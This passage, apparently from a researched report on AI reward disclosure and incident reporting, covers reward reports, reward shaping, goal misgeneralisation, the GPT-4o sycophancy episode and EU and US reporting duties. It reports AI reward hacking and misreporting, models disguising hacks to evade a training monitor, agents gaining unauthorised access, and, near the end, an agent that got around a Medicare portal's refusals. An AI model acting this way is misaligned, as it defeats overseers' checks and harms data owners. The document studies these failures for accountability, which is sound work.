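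A check on a booking agent might test only whether there is a confirmation number. The 900-euro room and a room in the wrong city would both pass.

### The Reward Report

Gilbert and colleagues turned these questions into a template with six sections and filled it in for several systems, including Project Flow, a real research platform for controlling traffic with reinforcement learning. Their Project Flow report describes a hypothetical deployment at a freeway exit near Oakland, California. In this scenario, the state transport department, Caltrans, runs a central controller that recommends lanes and speeds to subscribing self-driving cars to prevent waves of stop-and-go traffic.

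| Section | What the designer has to state | Entry in the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward is in use and whom to contact | Caltrans runs a trial from 1 January 2021 |
| Optimization intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what the designer monitors without rewarding it, and known failures | Reward for steady speed and safe gaps; the number of vehicles per hour is only monitored |
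| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects and how they can object | Two city governments can contest its performance every six weeks |
| Implementation | How the designer built the reward, measures its terms and trains the system | Cameras, radar and laser sensors; a reward counts half as much if it comes about two minutes later |
| Evaluation | How the designer tested the system and how far the results apply to real use | Tests on a simulated ring road, then on a simulated freeway |
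| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events require a revision, and what has changed | Revision after any collision or near miss |

The reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t)=v_{\text{des}}-|v_{\text{des}}-v(t)|-\alpha\sum_i\max[h_{\max}-h_i(t),0].$$

The desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$ is 25 metres per second, $v(t)$ is the actual speed of the traffic, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between subscribed car $i$ and the vehicle in front. The gap should be at least $h_{\max}=1$ second, and $\alpha=0.1$ sets the weight of this rule. If the traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car has a gap of 0.6 seconds, the reward is $25-5-0.04=19.96$.

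A road safety agency could see from this formula how lightly the reward penalises close following. If one car closes its gap from a full second to almost nothing, the controller loses 0.1, which it can recover by raising the traffic's speed by only 0.1 metres per second. The controller still has a reason to avoid crashes, because a collision would end the simulation and all further reward. But the agency could ask why the designers gave close following such a small weight, which it could not do if it knew only that the reward "includes safe distances".

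#### Updates after deployment

The report ends with a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider its main difference from other documentation. In the traffic example, the controller performs worse on the real road than in simulation. By February the engineers suspect that their simulated stretch of 500 metres is too short for typical traffic patterns to develop, and they extend it to 800 metres. In April, officials notice that the controller slows down diesel vehicles near the exit. They start monitoring these vehicles but leave the reward unchanged, because there have been no more accidents or complaints. In June, residents of a neighbouring city complain about noise and pollution from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the earlier entries, conclude that the controller has been discouraging diesel vehicles from using the exit, and set up a task force.

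The reward formula has no term for diesel vehicles, so nobody could have found this problem by reading it. The problem appeared only once real drivers responded to the controller. The report therefore needs updates after deployment, although this case is invented and can only illustrate how they would help.

A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and test results. A developer could issue a new card with each version, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that this would not be enough. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. A company can also replace the model behind an online service without any outwardly visible change. In the traffic example, the officials needed the April entry because it recorded a decision to wait and the reasons for it. *Dynamic Documentation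 for AI Systems* (2023) suggests also using the language of reinforcement learning to describe other systems that their designers keep adjusting with data from use.

#### A report on a real chatbot

Users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, could vote on each reply, and Meta planned to use the votes in later training. Gilbert and colleagues prepared the chatbot's Reward Report from public documents and correspondence with the designers. According to the report, users of the largest version reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of replies and marked 1.15 per cent as off topic. If people vote only on exceptionally good or bad replies, the votes reveal little about the rest, and the chatbot may be less helpful than the votes suggest.

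Other entries record what the public could not find out. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model, and it was unclear how much weight users' votes would have compared with labels from paid workers. The template makes such gaps easy to see, but a company can still leave them unfilled.

### Does the reward let outsiders foresee behaviour?

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* argues that the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so outsiders should examine the specification before the system is in use. For example, Gilbert and colleagues point out that navigation software using the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether it minimises arrival time or fuel. Someone who knows which it minimises can predict the kind of route it will choose.

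Applied to agents, the argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders can understand the reward that the developer discloses.
2. They can work out from it which behaviour earns the most.
3. Training produces an agent that pursues what the reward measures, including in situations it has not met before.

If all three are true, outsiders can foresee how the agent will behave. Each is true in some cases and false in others.

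#### Can outsiders understand the reward?

People can read a disclosed reward if it is a short formula. They can also read an automatic check, although they may overlook a loophole such as an editable test file. A reward model is usually a large neural network, and its weights are not rules that a person could read. No one could search them to find out how much asking the user a question lowers the agent's reward.

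Publishing the weights would still be useful because outsiders could test the model. A consumer group could write 1,000 pairs of booking records that differ only in whether the agent asks before it pays. If the model scored the record with the question lower in 800 of the pairs, the group would have good evidence that training discouraged questions. The developer could allow the same test without releasing the weights by scoring the group's examples on its own servers. But the test covers only behaviour that someone thought of. During training, an agent tries a huge number of outputs, and it may find one that scores well for a reason no rater or tester considered.

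#### Different rewards with the same best policy

Outsiders need the exact reward to work out which behaviour earns the most. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Klassen uses a bicycle to show how this can go wrong. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, but the goal is hard to find by trial and error, so the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the bicycle can collect more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

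Shaping is safe if the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. When one adds up these extra rewards over $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For the bicycle, a step back would lose the 3 points that a step forward gained, and a circle would earn nothing extra.

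The same applies to booking agents. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and the potential is 0.3 while the agent has a suitable room on hold and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.3 when it finds a room and loses 0.3 when it books the room or lets it go, so its total reward is the same as without shaping. If the developer leaves out the deduction, the agent can find and release four rooms and earn 1.2, more than the 1 it would get for a booking. The summary "We reward the agent for finding suitable rooms" describes both versions, so outsiders would need the formula to know which one the developer used.

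*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. Engineers often work without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics have used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

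Many rewards have the same best policy, so nobody can verify a disclosed reward just by watching the agent. A developer could publish one formula and train with another, and the agent's behaviour might fit both. Checking which formula the developer used would require access to the training records.

The best policy may be impossible to calculate even when the exact reward is known. The example with one question had only two options, and their success rates were known. A real agent faces millions of web pages, and its developer trains it by trial and error because nobody can calculate the best policy.

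#### One reward with different learned goals

An agent can earn a high reward throughout training and still learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the reward itself can be correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the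 coin in every training level.

A second experiment used a maze with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often put off opening the remaining chests to collect keys it could not use. Someone who knew only what the agent was rewarded for would not have predicted this.

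A similar mistake can occur without further training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$. Every example contained two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering, although its instructions were to give the result once it knew all the values.

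A developer might correctly reward a booking agent for staying within the user's limit, but train it on websites that always list the cheapest room first. The agent may then learn to book the first room on the page. On a site that lists the room with the highest commission first, it would book that room even if it cost 900 euros and exceeded the user's limit. To foresee this mistake, an outsider would need a description of the training tasks as well as the published reward.

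Varied training tasks make such mistakes less likely. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which aims for a high average return, can fail when the situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are too rare. For example, if task rewards range from 0 to 1 and only one training website in 1,000 lists an expensive room first, always taking the first room lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.001. The paper instead recommends training that minimises the agent's largest shortfall in any situation. This worked better in its experiments, but the agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

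The instructions a model receives during training can also change what it learns from a reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which developers add text to the training prompt that justifies an unwanted behaviour. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with that text instead of adopting it generally. In *Countdown-Code*, two small Qwen models exploited the editable test in nearly 100 per cent of attempts when the prompt contained such text, and hardly ever after the researchers removed it, although the reward stayed the same. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used this technique in training Claude models, and that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

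#### A weaker claim

An agent's reward shows outsiders which mistakes training failed to discourage, which helps them choose what to test, but it is not enough to predict what the agent will do. A regulator who learns that the reward deducts 0.1 for each question the agent asks and nothing for an unauthorized purchase could give the agent 100 requests with unclear price limits and count how often it buys without asking.

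A disclosed reward could also serve as evidence in court. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* calls for design choices to be open to challenge through litigation. In the hotel case, a reward that penalized questions but not unauthorized purchases would be evidence that the developer could have foreseen the 900-euro booking. It would not prove that the reward caused the booking, since Trip had also failed to pass on the limit.

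People can also debate the reward's aim without making predictions. If a travel company rewards its agent for earning commission, customers may reasonably object before anyone has measured how much more they pay.

### Trade secrets

Finding a good reward can take many expensive experiments, and competitors could copy it from a public report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that organisations may resist transparency for competitive reasons and describes the conflict between transparency and competition as an open problem. This objection to disclosure is strongest for a large collection of human comparisons or automatic tests, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. It is much weaker for a single number, such as the penalty for an unauthorized purchase.

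One solution is to show the full reward only to an independent reviewer who must keep it confidential. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that a reward function expresses an institution's intentions in mathematical form, so it should be reviewed as carefully as a policy document, by people independent of the strategy that pursues it. The reviewers would ask what the objective really optimises, when it fails and whether its time horizon is suitable. The paper applies these questions to the strategy of a $45 billion investment fund rather than to a trained agent, so it provides little evidence of how well they would work for a booking agent.

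With confidential review, the public has to trust the reviewer. The developer could make this easier by publishing a hash of the reward file before training, as with the logs described earlier. The hash would not prove that the developer trained the agent with that file.

### Gaming

People may also exploit a reward once they know it. If Room's developer announced an extra 0.2 for rooms with a guest rating of at least 9, a hotel rated 8.9 would know that a few fake reviews could earn its rooms the extra 0.2. Users can manipulate rewards as well. Meta used a classifier to exclude hostile users' feedback on BlenderBot 3, and the Reward Report asks how Meta would update it as those users learned to avoid detection. Publishing the classifier would make detection easier to avoid.

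The developer can reduce the risk by disclosing what the reward measures and how much each part counts, while keeping the details of its fraud detection secret. Keeping the reward secret also protects less than it seems to, because a large hotel chain may work out agents' preferences anyway by varying the descriptions of thousands of rooms and observing which ones agents book. A small hotel can't do this, so disclosure would reduce its disadvantage.

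The gaming objection is somewhat at odds with the claim that a reward reveals little about behaviour. If outsiders can't predict an agent's behaviour from its reward, hotels can't fully exploit the reward either. The two objections are still partly compatible, because a hotel profits from a small average advantage over thousands of bookings, while a regulator may need to know what an agent will do in a particular situation.

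Developers could also game a disclosure rule that covered only the reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as a different choice of starting values. A developer could remove a shaping term from the published reward and put the same guidance into the starting values. The guidance would not change the best policy, but it could affect what the agent has learned if training stops early. A developer could change an agent's behaviour more through training tasks or prompts, so a disclosure rule would have to cover these too.

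## What developers disclose about rewards

Some of the most detailed public information about the rewards used to train commercial models comes from developers explaining their own mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

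### A reward from thumbs-up buttons

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving ChatGPT's memory of its users and newer training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

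OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. A simplified example shows how combining them can go wrong. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Two new signals that reflect what users like each score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the three scores.

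| Signals in the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal (75%) and one new signal (25%) | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Main signal (50%) and both new signals (25% each) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If only one of the two new signals is added, the candid answer still scores higher, so testing each signal separately would reveal no problem. OpenAI's account does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for GPT-4o.

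The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests before the release, but none measured sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for some time. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would have done well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

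Outsiders had little chance to object beforehand because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance. OpenAI has acknowledged that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentioned user votes and too much weight on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI revealed in a fuller account that the vote-based reward was new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, then commented that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

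If OpenAI had disclosed the new reward earlier, someone like Lowe might have suspected flattery and tested for it, for example by showing the old and new models the same hundred bad plans. But OpenAI's own staff knew about the reward and about sycophancy and did not run this test. Outsiders would also have needed access to the model before its release. OpenAI recognised the problem after about two days of user feedback, so disclosing the reward on launch day would have gained little time.

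### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit in the company's models to a single reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch.

At the time, users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The published parts of its instructions include a request for playful language but do not mention goblins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

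To find the cause, OpenAI examined outputs its models had produced during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, it compared the scores of outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate, and many of GPT-5.5's examples contained goblins. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward, so it had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding agent.

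Disclosure would have helped less here than in the sycophancy case. Readers might well expect flattery from a model rewarded for thumbs-up votes, but they would have no reason to expect goblins after reading "We reward a playful, nerdy style." The engineers who designed the reward did not expect them either. They found the cause by comparing the scores of individual outputs, which outsiders do not have.

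The spread to other users could be more serious for a booking agent. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for asking business travellers fewer questions. The agent might then ask families fewer questions too. An accurate disclosure that the reward applied only to business travellers would falsely reassure families.

### Graders that could see the reasoning

A grader is the program or model that scores an agent's output in training. If the grader can read the reasoning trace, training may teach the agent to write reasoning that scores well, as in the example of Room's invented approvals.

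Anthropic reported a mistake of this kind in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

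The affected episodes all came from tasks on a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks, so the average share in these three areas must have been higher than 8 per cent. This matters for booking agents because many use a graphical interface. The effect also depends on the grader, since a model that judges everything it receives might reward a persuasive explanation, but the reasoning would not affect code that only checks for a confirmation number.

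In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research cites an earlier error, reported in the system card for Opus 4.6, that had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. This is reasonable, since the larger error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. But Redwood Research could make this argument only because Anthropic had published its mistakes, and a company that published nothing would have avoided the criticism.

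On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. Another is that developers should adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

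A guideline describes how developers should train models, but it does not show that every grader in a particular training run followed it. Although Anthropic generally avoided training on reasoning, a programming error created an exception. Anthropic also reports a second, deliberate exception, in which filters with access to earlier models' reasoning helped select training examples. A developer could provide better evidence by recording the exact text that each grader received, just as a deployer can record the exact input of each call to a model. A reviewer could then search these records for reasoning that the graders should not have received.

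### Training environments and reward hacking

A training environment is a practice task together with its tools and its grader. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the environments for loopholes and for instructions that conflicted with the reward. It found and fixed many problems, but the model still trained on some faulty environments, and Anthropic has not measured how well this check works. A separate check for tasks that would reward a model for acquiring power or resources found nothing concerning.

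Anthropic also monitors training as it happens. It tested one of the main components of this monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking. About 90 per cent of the examples triggered warnings often enough to count as a severe issue. The component did not reliably catch cases in which a model completed only the part of the task that the grader would check. A booking agent that gets a confirmation number but ignores the price would be one example. The component also missed a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

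Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to disguise hacks that the monitor had reliably detected. After one rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models to evade the monitor.

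These percentages measure how well the monitor performed on chosen examples, not how often Mythos Preview exploited its rewards in training. Anthropic says that some reward hacking occurred, and that the company has reduced its direct effects on the finished model but not eliminated them. A customer comparing two agents would need each agent's rate of reward hacking, measured on the same tasks.

The report gives more detail about a change Anthropic made after early internal use, when the model had sometimes gained access it should not have had or used destructive workarounds to finish its work. Anthropic added environments that penalise this behaviour and give no reward for completing the task. A model that hides a violation in these environments therefore has no task reward to keep, unlike the agent in the earlier example of Room, which kept the full reward for the booking after hiding an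 invented approval from the monitor.

Anthropic has removed some material from the report, including from the passage on environment checks, to protect its intellectual property. Readers can see where the cuts are but cannot judge whether the missing text would change their view of the checks.

### Intended behaviour and rewarded behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave, not what the models are rewarded for in training. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy while OpenAI was training GPT-4o with a signal that probably encouraged it. Someone who treated the Model Spec as a description of that training would have expected GPT-4o to become less sycophantic, but it became more so.

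A developer can create such a gap without being dishonest. It may sincerely want its booking agent to ask before spending money, and say so in a public document, while its grader counts only completed bookings. To find the gap, someone has to compare the document with the rewards themselves.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution and describe the process in its risk reports. It retired the goal on 19 October. The check had found nothing that Anthropic's existing reviews were missing, and a later repeat on a sample of training data also found nothing.

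This result is mildly reassuring, but the check looked for egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it could easily have missed subtle ones. A reward that slightly favours goblins does not contradict any obvious principle, and neither does a grader that doesn't take the price of a room into account. Anthropic plans to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them, but it has said that it may also use further guidelines and human preference labels, consistent with the constitution, without publishing them. Outsiders can therefore follow Anthropic's stated intentions more easily than its rewards.

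A model may also learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader wants, even when this conflicts with its developer's or user's wishes. OpenAI has described a way to test for this. Researchers train a model on invented documents so that it believes the grader has a certain preference, such as for one coding style. If the model then uses that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style. The researchers therefore give the grader and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, opposing preferences, so that the model has to side with one of them.

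Researchers could make a booking agent believe that the grader rewards booking without questions and that the user wants to approve every price. If the agent then usually booked without asking, that would be evidence that it was trying to satisfy the grader rather than the user. A disclosed reward would be a better guide to such a model's behaviour than a published constitution, at least when the model had correctly worked out what the grader rewarded.

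### Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to explain in their technical documentation what certain AI systems and models are "designed to optimise for", but does not require them to publish the explanation. The requirement appears in Annex IV for high-risk systems and in Annex XI for general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind most agents.

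| Document | Must it explain what the system or model optimises for? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV documentation for a high-risk system | Yes | National authorities, and outside assessors where the Act requires an outside assessment |
| Annex XI documentation for a general-purpose model | Yes | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Those companies |
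| Summary of the model's training content | No | The public |

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Annex IV duty will start later, with the other postponed duties for high-risk systems. Some developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the Annex XI documentation, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

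The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, includes a form for the Annex XI information. In one part of the form, with a recommended length of about 400 words, developers give a general description of the main stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. "We train the model on human preferences to make it more useful" might be an acceptable answer, and it would have been true of GPT-4o both before and after OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward. An authority that wanted the weights of the different signals would probably have to ask for them separately.

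The public may never see even the short answer that developers give in their documentation. Authorities have to request it, and the Act requires them to protect any trade secrets it contains. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the documentation. Developers do have to publish a summary of training content, but this covers the sources of the data and does not have to mention rewards.

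In the hotel case, the agent's reward might not appear in any of these documents. A booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Annex IV would not apply. Annex XI applies to the provider of the general-purpose model. Suppose Room's company took another developer's model and trained it further with a reward for completed bookings. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version roughly when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an agent to book hotels would hardly ever use that much. The original developer would have to document its own training, but it might not know about the reward for bookings.

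### How much the public can learn

Developers have become less open in general, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. In the 2025 edition, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, so the lower average does not mean that every company disclosed less. Each score also covers many topics, so a high score does not show that a company has disclosed its rewards.

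OpenAI's account of the goblins includes some of what a Reward Report would contain: the purpose of a reward, an unexpected effect and how the company measured it, and what the company changed. But OpenAI published it after retiring the Nerdy personality, and it covers only one of many signals. Anthropic's risk report describes checks on a whole training process, but outsiders could not use it to reconstruct the reward for a single task. A travel company choosing a model for its booking agent would learn from these documents what kinds of mistake to test for, but would still have to ask the developer how training had rewarded or penalised the model for asking questions and making unauthorised purchases.

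An outside organisation may soon provide more information about OpenAI's training. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI systems work against their developers' intentions. Under the terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine training data, versions of models saved during training, and records of how OpenAI intervened. It will then publish a report on training incentives, including whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions.

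OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that a reward had encouraged a model to evade its safeguards without learning what the reward was.

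## Incident reports and outside auditors

Disclosing an agent's reward may warn outsiders before the agent does harm. After harm occurs, they need an account of the incident, and usually only the developer or deployer has the records to write one.

### Incidents, near misses and serious incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a late safeguard had not prevented it. A serious incident causes harm above a certain threshold, and each law sets its own threshold.

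The 900-euro booking is an incident because the traveller's trip cost 550 euros more than the limit. If the bank had refused the payment, it would have been a near miss, and engineers could have learned just as much from it because both agents would have made the same mistakes. The booking is not a serious incident under any of the laws discussed below.

How events are classified and counted can also depend partly on how journalists frame them. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents and hazards. Its *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises real breaches by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the explanation of its label begins with the potential dangers of AI development because these were the article's main subject.

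### What a useful report contains

The report "An agent booked a room that was too expensive" is true of the hotel case, but it is too brief for any other company to use to prevent the same mistake. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists nine things that a report of a serious incident should cover. The booking does not require such a report, but it can illustrate what each of the nine entries might contain.

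| The report should give | Possible entry for the hotel case |
|---|---|
| Start and end | 1 October 2026, 10:20:40 to 10:21:34 |
| Harm and victim | One traveller, 550 euros over the limit |
| Chain of events | Trip left out the price limit and later approved the room automatically |
| Model involved | The exact version behind each agent |
| Available evidence | Both agents' logs, the booking site's record and the hotel's page as Room received it |
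| The company's response | Trip's software now copies the limit into every request |
| Recommended action by authorities | None |
| Root cause | The text Trip's model had in view when it wrote to Room, and why no safeguard stopped the purchase |
| Related patterns | Trip left out the limit in 212 other bookings, and 9 of them exceeded it |

The last two entries are the most useful to other companies because they show whether a better instruction would be enough and whether the mistake was a rare accident. They also take the longest to prepare, so the Code allows companies to leave them out of the first report.

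For investigators to have the evidence that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends, companies have to start keeping it before anything goes wrong. According to the law firm act legal, the signs of a coming incident are often scattered, and software may have overwritten them by the time the company notices. Under the Code, companies keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

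Companies may fear that a detailed report will be used against them. According to act legal, the European Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### Four reporting duties

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the national authority where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
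| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
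| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Code is voluntary, but it spells out a binding duty in the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. The Commission notes that this part of the Code is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

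The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) explains that this year's amending law left the AI Act's general starting date unchanged. But Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the same law postponed the other duties for those systems.

#### Ordinary agents

Like the logging duties, Article 73 would probably not cover the 900-euro room. If the same mistake cost 10,000 travellers 550 euros each, the total of 5.5 million euros might be serious harm to property, but the agent would still fall outside Article 73. Thousands of small overcharges would also fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

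An ordinary agent, such as one used for hiring, could cause a reportable incident. If it rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, it would breach duties that protect fundamental rights. From December 2027, its provider would have to report this within 15 days of finding out. The discrimination would be hard to detect, though, because each rejection may look normal on its own.

The amending law also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI offered a hiring agent that used its own model, the report would go to the AI Office. A smaller company that built the same agent on OpenAI's model would normally report to a national authority. If both agents had the same fault, the two offices would have to compare their reports to discover it.

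#### Reports under the EU rules so far

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave each other hints. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. They could do this because the edits were public and the agents had given names, though nobody had verified the names.

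The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report but declined to say when, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline. In another case, RubyGems, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Euractiv adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not meet the conditions for reporting.

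### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tests all four duties. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a question about medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

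Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
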